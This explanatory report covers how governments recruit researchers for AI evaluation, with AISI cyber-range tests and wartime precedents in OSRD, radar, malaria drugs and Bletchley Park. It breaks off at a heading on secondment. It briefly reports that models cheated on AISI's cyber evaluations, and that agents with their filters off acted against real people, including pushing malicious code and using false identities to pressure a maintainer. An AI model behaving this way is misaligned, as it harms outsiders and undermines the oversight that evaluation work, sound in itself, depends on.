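# How governments bring academic experts into AI evaluation and safety work

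## Why governments need outside researchers to test AI systems

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments want such tests for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because these models may help people attack computer networks or make weapons. Without their own tests, officials have only the developers' account of a model. Some tests take place after a model is released, but a pre-deployment evaluation takes place before release, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back.

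Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates American and foreign systems and recruits through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the US defence department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks.

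An evaluation calls for several kinds of specialist, and one British test is enough to show why.

### The 32-step network attack

AISI uses a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called The Last Ones to test whether an AI model can carry out a cyber attack on a company by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of four subnets and about 20 machines, and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. Along the way, it has to map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer programs.

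Designing that network, with weaknesses that link into a chain and behave as they would in a real firm, is a job for people who break into networks for a living. AISI credits SpecterOps, an American security company, with designing and building its ranges, in a testimonial that the company published in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The institute had earlier adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that it moved on because the puzzles were too simple and too unlike real networks, and barely represented the monitoring that a defender would have in place.

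Next, an engineer has to run the model. A language model only produces text, so the engineer wraps it in an agent, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and repeats the cycle. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up for The Last Ones. The agent can use the hacking tools in Kali Linux, a standard kit for security testers, and up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the record of an attempt grows too long for the model to read, a summary replaces the older part. The testers make several independent attempts because the same model can succeed on one and fail on the next.

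The size of the token budget affects how capable a model appears. McFadyen and her co-authors tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found that larger budgets raised scores substantially on several of them, including cyber security. Newer models tended to show their advantage only at the large budgets, so a tester who stops early may report that a new model is no better than the last one when it is better. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models across years. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what the models can do. By July 2026 the institute was warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

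For this kind of test, computing costs much less than the labour of the people who build the range and read the results. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 on two of Anthropic's Opus models, so ten attempts come to less than $1,000.

The last job is to judge the result. Scoring is easy, because the 32 steps fall into nine milestones and the score is how far the model got. Interpreting the score takes more experts. The figure of 20 human hours is an estimate. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. Its top difficulty level assumes ten or more years of experience, so a fair human comparison requires senior experts, whose time is expensive. Someone must also check how the model got its score. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating behaviour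 in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What the test found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

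Interpreting such small samples takes statistical expertise. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the standard exact 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. With 6 in 10, it runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. These intervals overlap so much that the rise from three to six would not by itself show that the newer version was better. It is more persuasive that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial-control range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

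The Last Ones was also an easier target than a well-run company's network. It had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and began building harder ranges.

The hardest of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. This time the designers planted no route to the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra still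 reached it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. On the same statistical test, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate above about 74 per cent. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

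The result should be discounted somewhat. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so the test is better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of how they would get in. No human team was watching for them, and one of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI, however, regards the figures as a minimum, since better tools or a human helper could improve on them. Weighing these factors takes expertise in both networks and AI models, which few people have.

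### Who has the skills, and where they work

Testing AI systems also requires expertise outside cyber security. Machine-learning researchers build the agents and work out how to get the best performance from a model. Statisticians decide how many runs are enough and how far a result will generalise. AISI has released software for this statistical work, including a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate has settled.

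Biologists and chemists write the test questions and laboratory tasks, and judge whether a model's advice would work in practice. Systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts to succeed at laboratory work, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Establishing the first finding requires PhD-level researchers for comparison, and establishing the second requires a laboratory and volunteers. Some studies need someone who understands both biology and code, such as the one AISI published in October 2026 on whether AI coding agents can re-create specialised biological software from limited published information.

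Most people with the machine-learning skills needed to test AI systems work for companies. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, 70.7 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, while 20 per cent went into academia. In 2011 the two shares were almost equal, at about 41 per cent each. The 2022 figures are four years old and cover only first jobs, and they leave out the many good engineers and security testers who have no doctorate. They still show a clear shift towards industry, and governments have to compete for the people who don't go there.

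Universities matter more than the 20 per cent suggests. They train future researchers, they have much of the expertise in biology and chemistry, and their staff do not depend on an AI developer for their salaries (though some have company grants or consultancies). Five people, all at AISI, wrote the study of token budgets, and one also listed an affiliation with Oxford and another with Harvard.

Governments have modest numbers of technical staff to test AI systems. The UK's AISI had more than 100 in mid-2026, a large team for a public body of this kind, and a budget of £66 million a year. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Recruitment has been difficult in the United States, where CAISI has advertised for technical staff under a special hiring power on the grounds that NIST faces a "severe shortage of candidates".

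Governments can work around the shortage through secondments, temporary postings in which researchers work for government while keeping their university or company jobs. Governments also contract out the work, as AISI did with its ranges, or ask researchers for a few days of advice.

Governments should not pay outsiders to do all the testing, because government bodies have knowledge of their own to contribute. AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators are unusually well placed to bring national security information into a test. A university team can test whether a model will explain a step in making a nerve agent, but it probably has no way to learn whether a hostile group is stuck on that step.

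### Why part of the work is sensitive

A good test of a model's dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological or chemical weapon, is itself dangerous because the examiner needs the right answers to mark it. A full set of questions with a marking scheme would be useful to someone trying to build such a weapon. Even the score alone can help an attacker choose which model to ask.

Testing unreleased models also poses a commercial risk to developers. A developer has often spent heavily on a model that competitors would like to study, and a leaked result could embarrass the company or move its share price. Testers usually see such a model under an access agreement, in which a developer voluntarily lets a government body test its models. AISI has worked with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under such agreements.

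Developers fit their public models with filters that block dangerous requests, and testers who want to know what a model can do at its worst need those filters switched off. This gives them a more dangerous tool than the public can buy. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with the filters off and access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But the institute admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents. A faulty prompt was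 part of the cause, because in some runs it left the agent with no apparent way to solve the task within its limits.

All of this can be sensitive without being classified. By law, only people with the right security clearance and a need to know may see classified information. A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see such information. Much of the testing described above involves no classified information and requires no clearance, and AISI publishes a good deal of it. Researchers need a clearance when a test draws on intelligence about what hostile states or groups can do, or when the government classifies the result.

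### Four difficulties

Speed is the most obvious concern. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. If a government takes half a year to sign a contract or appoint a scientist, the models will have advanced before the work starts, and the scientist may no longer be available.

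Developers, researchers and outsiders all need to be able to trust the testing process. A developer that shares an unreleased model needs to know that its details won't leak to a rival, perhaps through a researcher who later takes a job there. The researcher needs to know that officials won't suppress an embarrassing finding. And outsiders have reason to ask whether someone who came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and may return, will judge that company's model strictly.

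Security clearance rules limit what officials can share with the scientists they need to talk to. The scientist who best understands a model may not be allowed to see the intelligence that would make a test realistic, and officials with access to that intelligence may not understand the model. The background investigation for a clearance takes time, and foreign citizenship, which is common among AI researchers, can complicate or prevent approval.

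Friction with the military is harder to resolve through good administration because it comes from what is being tested. A test of whether a model can break into a network also shows how useful the model would be as a weapon. Defence and intelligence agencies such as the NSA know the most about the threats, but they also have an interest in using the same capabilities. Some of the researchers a government most wants will not do weapons work, or fear that safety testing will turn into it.

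## Authority, money and university contracts for a fast start

At the start of 1940, the US government had hardly any means of paying universities for research outside agriculture. By November, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were developing radar for the government, and by the end of the war it had placed more than 2,500 research contracts. Two bodies managed this work: the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which began in June 1940, and the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which absorbed it a year later. Their work is the best-documented case of a government recruiting academic experts quickly.

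*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) takes its contract figures from OSRD's records in the US National Archives. Its account of the agency's day-to-day work draws partly on memoirs and histories by people who had run it, and Gross and Sampat warn that those people had policy aims of their own. The contract figures are therefore better established than the anecdotes.

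### From proposal to committee in three weeks

The proposal came from Vannevar Bush, an engineer and former vice-president of MIT who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation. France was collapsing, and Bush feared that the United States would enter the war without the weapons it needed. In mid-June he took a one-page plan to President Franklin Roosevelt, who approved it. Gross and Sampat date the meeting to 12 June in their 2022 paper but to 14 June in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021). Roosevelt wrote to Bush on 15 June asking him to lead the new committee, and an order of 27 June created it, according to Gross and Sampat's *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020). The members first met on 2 July.

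The order allowed NDRC to do research itself or to contract for it with universities, companies and individuals. The members chose contracts at their first meeting. Bush had promised that the committee would only "aid and supplement" the research of the Army and Navy, which made the committee easier for them to accept, though OSRD later quarrelled with parts of the services.

The first money came from funds the President controlled, so Bush did not have to wait for Congress. NDRC spent $6.2 million in the year to June 1941 and placed more than 200 contracts. Roosevelt expanded the scheme because of its early results. His executive order of 28 June 1941 set up OSRD under Bush, added medical research and gave more weight to turning research into usable equipment. It also moved the agency onto regular funding from Congress, by which time Bush had a year of work to show. Spending rose to $39.6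 million in the next year and $142.5 million the year after. Total spending came to about $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

Bush could also go directly to the President. He did so sparingly, but Gross and Sampat think this access gave him more freedom than another director would have had. For example, he took on medical research only after he was assured that Roosevelt would back him in disputes with other agencies.

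The other members of NDRC drew their first recruits largely from people they already knew. Karl Compton was president of MIT, James Conant was president of Harvard, and Frank Jewett headed both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Labs, the telephone industry's research laboratory. Richard Tolman was a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The commissioner of patents and one representative each from the Army and the Navy completed the committee. The heads of OSRD's divisions were typically volunteers.

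The committee could not find everyone it needed through personal acquaintance, so in the summer of 1940 it also surveyed universities about their staff, facilities and current research. Its officials called the list "the Bible" and consulted it throughout the war. By October 1941, OSRD's research had involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists, by a count based on a standard directory of scientists.

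### How the research contract worked

A project could begin with an idea from a scientist, one of the armed services or an allied government. One of NDRC's specialist sections turned the idea into a short plan that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and duration. The committee voted on these plans at weekly meetings, and Bush made the final decision. He could authorise urgent work immediately, and an ordinary review could take less than a week.

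The contractor then received a letter of intent, a written promise that a contract would follow, and started work. The two sides signed the full contract weeks or months later. This gave lawyers time to negotiate without delaying the laboratory's work, but the contractor had to trust the government to complete the deal on fair terms.

The contract required little more than investigating a stated problem and delivering a final report by a set date. The contractor was free to choose the methods. Many contracts ran for only about six months, with an informal understanding that NDRC would extend them if the work went well. This suited research, because nobody can specify its results in advance, and it gave the government regular chances to stop paying for work that wasn't succeeding.

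NDRC left most of the research in universities to avoid uprooting their staff. It paid them on a principle of "no gain, no loss", under which a contractor should neither profit from the work nor subsidise it. Payments covered the direct costs of the project and also overhead, which is a share of general costs such as buildings and administration. Paying overhead was new at the time. Without it, a university that lent its laboratories to the government would have had to find the money for those general costs elsewhere.

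Patents caused more trouble. NDRC's original clause, later called the short form, let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. NDRC was asking them to lend their best people, at cost, for work that was often close to their own business. They feared losing the right to use an invention while the government licensed it to a competitor.

After long negotiations, NDRC wrote a second clause, the long form, which gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it for defence. NDRC had wanted a licence for all government purposes but failed to get one. NDRC kept the short form for medical research and for projects where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, as it did at the big university laboratories. The atomic contracts began on the long form, but the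 contractors agreed to switch to the short form once a bomb looked possible.

### Where the money went

OSRD's ten largest university contractors received 61.5 per cent of its research money, and its ten largest company contractors received 12.5 per cent. The table shows the top five universities and the top company, using Gross and Sampat's figures.

| Contractor | Contract value | Share of OSRD research spending | NDRC member with a tie to it |
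|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% | Compton |
| Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% | Tolman |
| Harvard | $29.1 million | 6.3% | Conant |
| Columbia | $27.1 million | 5.9% | None |
| University of California | $14.6 million | 3.2% | None |
| Western Electric | $15.2 million | 3.3% | Jewett (the company part-owned Bell Labs) |

MIT, Caltech and Harvard together received 46 per cent, and each had a president or professor on the original committee. They were also among the strongest scientific institutions in the country, and MIT and Caltech each hosted a huge central laboratory, so their share does not prove favouritism. But committee insiders who recruit people they know will tend to find them at their own institutions. NDRC's leaders expected this criticism and accepted it because they ranked speed and quality above cost and an even spread of money, a choice that is difficult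 for a public body to defend in peacetime.

### The Radiation Laboratory

In the autumn of 1940 a British mission led by Henry Tizard gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that made microwave radar practical. NDRC set up a central laboratory at MIT to exploit it. MIT already had a few microwave specialists, could attract more, and was close to the sea and Boston's airport, where the scientists could run tests. NDRC named it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise the work.

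Research began on 10 November 1940, five months after Bush saw Roosevelt and several months before MIT had a final contract. Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, started with about 20 scientists. By January 1941 they were testing radar sets on MIT's roofs, and in February the Army asked them to make experimental sets for its aircraft. The laboratory hired professors, industrial engineers, students and recent graduates from around the country. By 1943 it had made enough progress on the core technology to shift much of its effort to engineering, production and use in the field.

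The radar laboratory at MIT had about 4,000 staff at its peak, while OSRD, which funded it, never had more than about 1,500 people, of whom 850 were full-time and paid. By placing the laboratory at MIT, the government gained this larger workforce without having to make each scientist a civil servant. The laboratory supported research on more than 100 radar systems, and by 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion worth of radar.

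Someone suggested dividing the microwave work among several universities because the laboratory had grown too large. NDRC decided against this, since the parts of a radar system depend on one another and a split would have made coordination and security harder. It did move the work on jamming enemy radar, which had different aims, staff and security requirements, to a separate laboratory at Harvard that grew to about 800 people.

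Military testers who worked without expert help often misused new equipment, devised their own tests or drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists into the field with it. AI testers make a similar mistake when they give a model too small a token budget.

### The Uranium Committee

NDRC's atomic research began much more slowly. In 1939, Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium to study nuclear fission, after the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged him to act. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory that later became NIST. The Uranium Committee joined NDRC in June 1940 and placed contracts with several universities that autumn. Briggs later asked for three times as much money and placed over a dozen new contracts, but even then the programme cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

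Meanwhile, British scientists worked out that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, whereas earlier estimates had run to tons. They sent their findings to Briggs, who put them in his safe and did not show them to his committee. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in August 2026, tells this story, citing Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew to the United States and pressed the findings on American scientists.

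In October 1941 Bush took the question to Roosevelt, who told him to go ahead. After the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, OSRD pursued five ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. It had dropped one by the spring of 1943 and another soon after. By May 1943, when it handed the programme to the Army, OSRD had placed more than 100 atomic contracts worth $19 million and had spent $28 million on radar.

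From June 1940 the radar and uranium programmes had the same parent body, legal powers and kind of contract. Authority and money were evidently not enough without someone in charge who would circulate important findings and press for a larger effort. But Briggs was only partly to blame. NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military value, and an independent panel of physicists recommended more work but expected useful results to take years. The radar scientists also had a British device they could test on a bench, while the uranium scientists had only calculations and unfinished experiments. A more energetic chairman would probably have saved time, but it is unclear from the record how much.

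### Testing drugs that companies owned

Much of OSRD's work produced new equipment, but researchers in its malaria programme spent much of their time testing other people's products, which makes the programme a closer parallel to AI evaluation. When Japan seized Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all its supply of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD's Committee on Medical Research looked for substitutes and supported research or testing on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. Some of the committee's medical trials used prisoners and people in institutions, which would not be allowed today.

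Drug companies did not want to reveal promising compounds to their rivals, so the committee let them submit information in confidence. The final survey covered compounds from more than 100 companies and institutions. Many companies took part without a formal contract, perhaps because they disliked the short-form patent clause. The secrecy caused a long argument inside the programme. Its leader, William Mansfield Clark, focused on protecting the companies' interests, while Bush and the head of the medical committee wanted to share more of the results.

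The military finally used atabrine, which companies had sold before the war. Soldiers disliked its side effects, and it took until 1943 to establish that it was safe and effective. Malaria cases then fell sharply. Careful testing of atabrine helped the troops more during the war than the new drugs did, because the best new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late. The companies' cooperation depended on a bargain much like AISI's access agreements.

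### AISI's collaborations and grants

AISI's simplest arrangement with universities is a joint project. An early version of AISI's *Academic Engagement* lists work with Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley, on reducing deception by AI models, and with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University on "unlearning", the removal of unwanted knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Academics could apply at any time with a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal. Projects usually lasted four to six months, and AISI decided case by case whether to provide money or computing power. The partners published their results or released the code and data.

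AISI's first grant scheme covered the risks AI poses to wider systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. It opened in October 2024, and AISI announced 20 awards about five and a half months later, in April 2025. A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project from March 2025. AISI's *Grants* timetable allowed two to four weeks for a first selection, about two weeks to improve the proposal and up to four weeks for a decision. If AISI kept to that timetable, an applicant would have had an answer in eight to ten weeks.

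The largest scheme, the Alignment Project, began on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. The fund was large for the field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder in the area, had put roughly $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Other funders then joined, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, and the total reached £27 million.

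AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, which is about 7.5 per cent of all applications and 59 per cent of those shortlisted. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and the average was about £450,000.

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their plans with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals, and the sponsors had no part in that decision. NDRC's division heads had likewise helped contractors write proposals before the committee reviewed them.

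The winners came from many fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. John Duchi leads another Stanford project, on the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Some of the money came from outside AISI. A Canadian research programme funded the two winning projects at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta (Amii, 2026).

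These grants support long-term research more than the testing of particular models. AISI's descriptions of its three showcase projects don't mention secret information or unreleased models. A scheme like this can bring many academics into the field, but the government still needs other arrangements for sensitive tests.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also won a grant, to develop an AI system that would be safe by design. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* shows that Bengio sits on the project's own advisory board, though the board may not have had any say over the award. The fund's corporate backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria.

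### How long the awards took

AISI's *How to apply* set a fast timetable, with expressions of interest due on 10 September 2025, full proposals on 15 October and decisions between 5 and 19 November. AISI announced the awards on 19 February 2026, 23 weeks after the first deadline and three months after the last planned decision date, though grantees may have heard earlier. The timetable allowed one week for the first selection, which looks optimistic for more than 800 applications.

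NDRC could decide in a week partly because it had far fewer proposals to compare. It picked a problem and a suitable contractor, then reviewed that contractor's plan. AISI invited applications from around the world, so it had to treat the applicants fairly. It also had to carry out due-diligence checks and follow British subsidy rules.

In AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), one applicant asked how to recruit researchers if a project had to begin within two weeks of a November decision. AISI recommended four to six months for the projects it funded directly, so a slow appointment could use up much of the grant period. A fast start favours groups that already have staff to spare. NDRC openly favoured such groups too, preferring contractors who needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment.

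AISI's terms are stricter than NDRC's in some respects. Its funding agreement is non-negotiable, whereas NDRC adjusted its standard wording for particular contractors. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can cover a project's costs for a month or two until it is paid, but a small nonprofit may struggle.

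Researchers who change fields also need to know whether the money will continue. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August, AISI said on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. NDRC's six-month contracts were shorter than many of AISI's grants, but a contractor whose work was going well could expect an extension.

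### Open calls or personal approaches

*Industrializing a small field* uses Bush's example to argue that funders should seek out senior academics. It criticizes AI safety funders for relying on a "pull" approach, in which they publish a form and wait for applications. It recommends a "push" approach, in which funders decide what research is missing, find professors who work on something close to it, and offer them enough money to redirect their whole research group.

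The essay gives one detailed example. In 2010 the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell published a theory of "covert adversaries", people who will cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. Researchers who study how to verify agreements about AI have adopted the idea, but the essay reports no public sign that an AI safety funder had asked either man to do more of this work. It also links to an argument by Boyd Kane that training fellowships reject more than 95 per cent of qualified applicants because there are too few mentors. If Kane is right, attracting more beginners to apply won't help much, while recruiting an established professor would add a mentor.

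The lack of a public record is weak evidence, since a private conversation or a polite refusal would not leave one. The Alignment Project also attracted prominent economists and several cryptographers through an open call, so senior people from other fields sometimes apply. The essay mentions the cryptographers but notes that only one of their grants is explicitly about verification. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of AISI, also directly recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge in its first 11 weeks in 2023.

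Bush's own agency used both methods. OSRD's medical committee invited laboratories to send in proposals, and more than 30 specialist committees reviewed them and gave each a letter grade. When an important problem drew no proposals, members of the medical committee approached the researchers they thought most suitable. This seems a better model than either method alone. An open call reaches people the funder has never heard of and spreads the money beyond the funder's friends, and a personal approach can then fill the gaps. AISI could do this too, because it can already see from its 800 applications which problems nobody offered to work on.

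### How far the wartime case applies

OSRD's scientists accepted disruption, low pay and tight secrecy for a few years because they wanted to win the war. That motive was unusually strong, since the United States conscripted more than 10 million men and nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. Some AI researchers feel a similar urgency, but many do not, and those who do can disagree about whether to work for a government, which a faster contract would not resolve.

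The wartime agency also had clear customers. The Army and Navy helped choose the problems and bought the finished radar sets by the thousand. Despite arguments over details, nobody disputed that the services were the users. It is less clear who will use an AI evaluation. Ministers, the developer and foreign governments may all want the result for different reasons, and under a voluntary agreement the developer can decide what to do about it. If nobody has to act on the findings, paying scientists quickly does not ensure that their work has any effect.

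Universities are a weaker base for AI evaluation and safety work than they were for radar in 1940, when they employed many of the leading physicists and contracts with a dozen campuses could mobilise much of the field. Most new AI PhDs now go to industry, and companies own the most advanced models. A "no gain, no loss" contract can free a professor from teaching but is unlikely to tempt an engineer away from a much higher salary. The companies with the most expertise also make the products the government wants to test, which was rarely a problem with radar.

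Parts of the contract could work in peacetime. A government could let trusted university groups start under a letter of intent, extend short contracts when the work goes well, and pay the full overhead. Letters of intent would suit work with public models better than work with secret ones, because a researcher who starts before the contract is ready may later find that the two sides disagree about what can be published.

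Gross and Sampat are cautious about copying OSRD. Bush warned in 1945 that methods which worked in war might not suit peacetime. Since then, the number of American universities able to do this kind of research has grown from dozens to nearly 300, and American research has already adopted OSRD's practice of paying overhead and some of its patent rules. A new central agency would have to deal with many capable organisations with their own plans. Politics may also be more divided now, and private companies often have to put the results into practice.

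Gross and Sampat think the case for the OSRD model is strongest in acute crises, where losses can grow rapidly if nobody contains the problem quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US National Institutes of Health was slow to take up new problems, partly because it relied on researchers to propose projects and on other scientists to review them. Gross and Sampat suggest that governments prepare emergency grants and contracts inside existing agencies, or design a separate agency to activate in a crisis. Either would have to balance speed against openness and a fair distribution of money.

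## Hiring and seconding researchers into government

Governments also bring researchers onto their own staff, permanently or on loan, rather than contracting with them at their universities. They do this because some AI testing requires daily access to unreleased models or to officials who know the threats. The legal route largely determines how soon researchers can start, who pays their salaries and whether they have a university job to return to.

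### How Bletchley Park found its codebreakers

Before the Second World War, Alastair Denniston ran Britain's Government Code and Cypher School, a small codebreaking agency that moved to Bletchley Park in 1939. He expected to need far more staff as soon as war began, but he could not advertise secret work. So he asked people he trusted in the universities, including First World War codebreakers who had returned to Cambridge, to suggest names. Some of the people they suggested attended short training courses before the war.

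Denniston also arranged the funding early. He recalled in 1944 that the Treasury had approved 56 senior posts at £600 a year, and 30 posts at £3 a week for women graduates who knew at least two of the necessary languages. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, he wrote to the Foreign Office that he had already begun calling up "men of the Professor type". Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician on the list, reported for work the next day.

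The recruits then brought in others. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, recruited his former student John Herivel and his friend Stuart Milner-Barry, a chess player. Milner-Barry then recruited the chess champion Hugh Alexander. Herivel arrived in January 1940, aged 21. Within weeks he guessed that lazy or tired German operators would give away their machine settings in the first messages of the day, and from May his idea helped Bletchley read the German air force's Enigma messages. An open competition might have found equally able people, but it would probably have taken longer.

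Official channels were much slower to supply support staff. On 21 October 1941, Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Milner-Barry bypassed their superiors and wrote to Winston Churchill. They asked for about 20 clerks for the punched-card section, about 20 trained typists, and members of the Women's Royal Naval Service to check the output of the codebreaking machines. The punched-card section was so short of clerks that it had stopped its night shifts, which delayed work on naval messages by at least 12 hours a day. The next day, Churchill ordered that the codebreakers should have all they wanted, on "extreme priority". The shortages had held up some of the country's best mathematicians, and an AI testing institute could make the same mistake by hiring well-known researchers without enough engineers to run their experiments.

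Denniston's method favoured people whom a few Oxford and Cambridge academics knew. It largely missed other universities and, at first, most mathematicians, because the older codebreakers preferred linguists and classicists. Women made up about three-quarters of Bletchley's staff by the end of the war, but few held senior codebreaking posts. Joan Clarke, a mathematician whom Welchman had taught, started in a clerical grade in 1940. She was first promoted to the better-paid grade of linguist, although she spoke no foreign language.

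### Open competition and direct hiring

Civil service rules exist partly to stop officials from hiring their friends. An American agency ordinarily fills a post by advertising it, rating and ranking the applicants, and giving preference to military veterans. The job is usually permanent, and the agency pays the salary. The process takes about 100 days on average, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, and a security clearance can add two to six months or more.

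The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, is trying to make these competitions less repetitive. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* reports that in July 2026 OPM told agencies to fill at least 60 per cent of their outside competitive hires from shared lists of candidates, so that several agencies can use one round of screening. Agencies must also test applicants' skills and plan specifically for AI hiring.

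CAISI avoids much of the ordinary hiring process through direct-hire authority, a legal power to fill posts for which candidates are scarce without the usual competitive ranking. For a post on its Frontier Assessment team, CAISI sends every applicant who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager, and veterans get no preference. Some well-qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs still have priority.

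Other parts of the process come from ordinary IT recruitment, because CAISI classes its AI scientists as IT specialists. Applicants must show IT-related experience in four areas, including customer service. Officials read only the first two pages of a CV, which leaves little room for an academic's publications. A degree does not count towards the requirements for this post, so applicants with a new PhD have to present their research as work experience.

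These are also fixed-term jobs. CAISI can extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition, but the first year may be a trial period. The job then ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. A scientist who does good work could still lose the job because an official delays or policy changes. The risk matters less to a new PhD than to a tenured professor, who would have to resign or persuade the university to grant leave.

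The British civil service normally hires through open competition. AISI does too, but it has more freedom over pay than most of the civil service, and it takes some researchers on secondment.

### Lending a researcher to government

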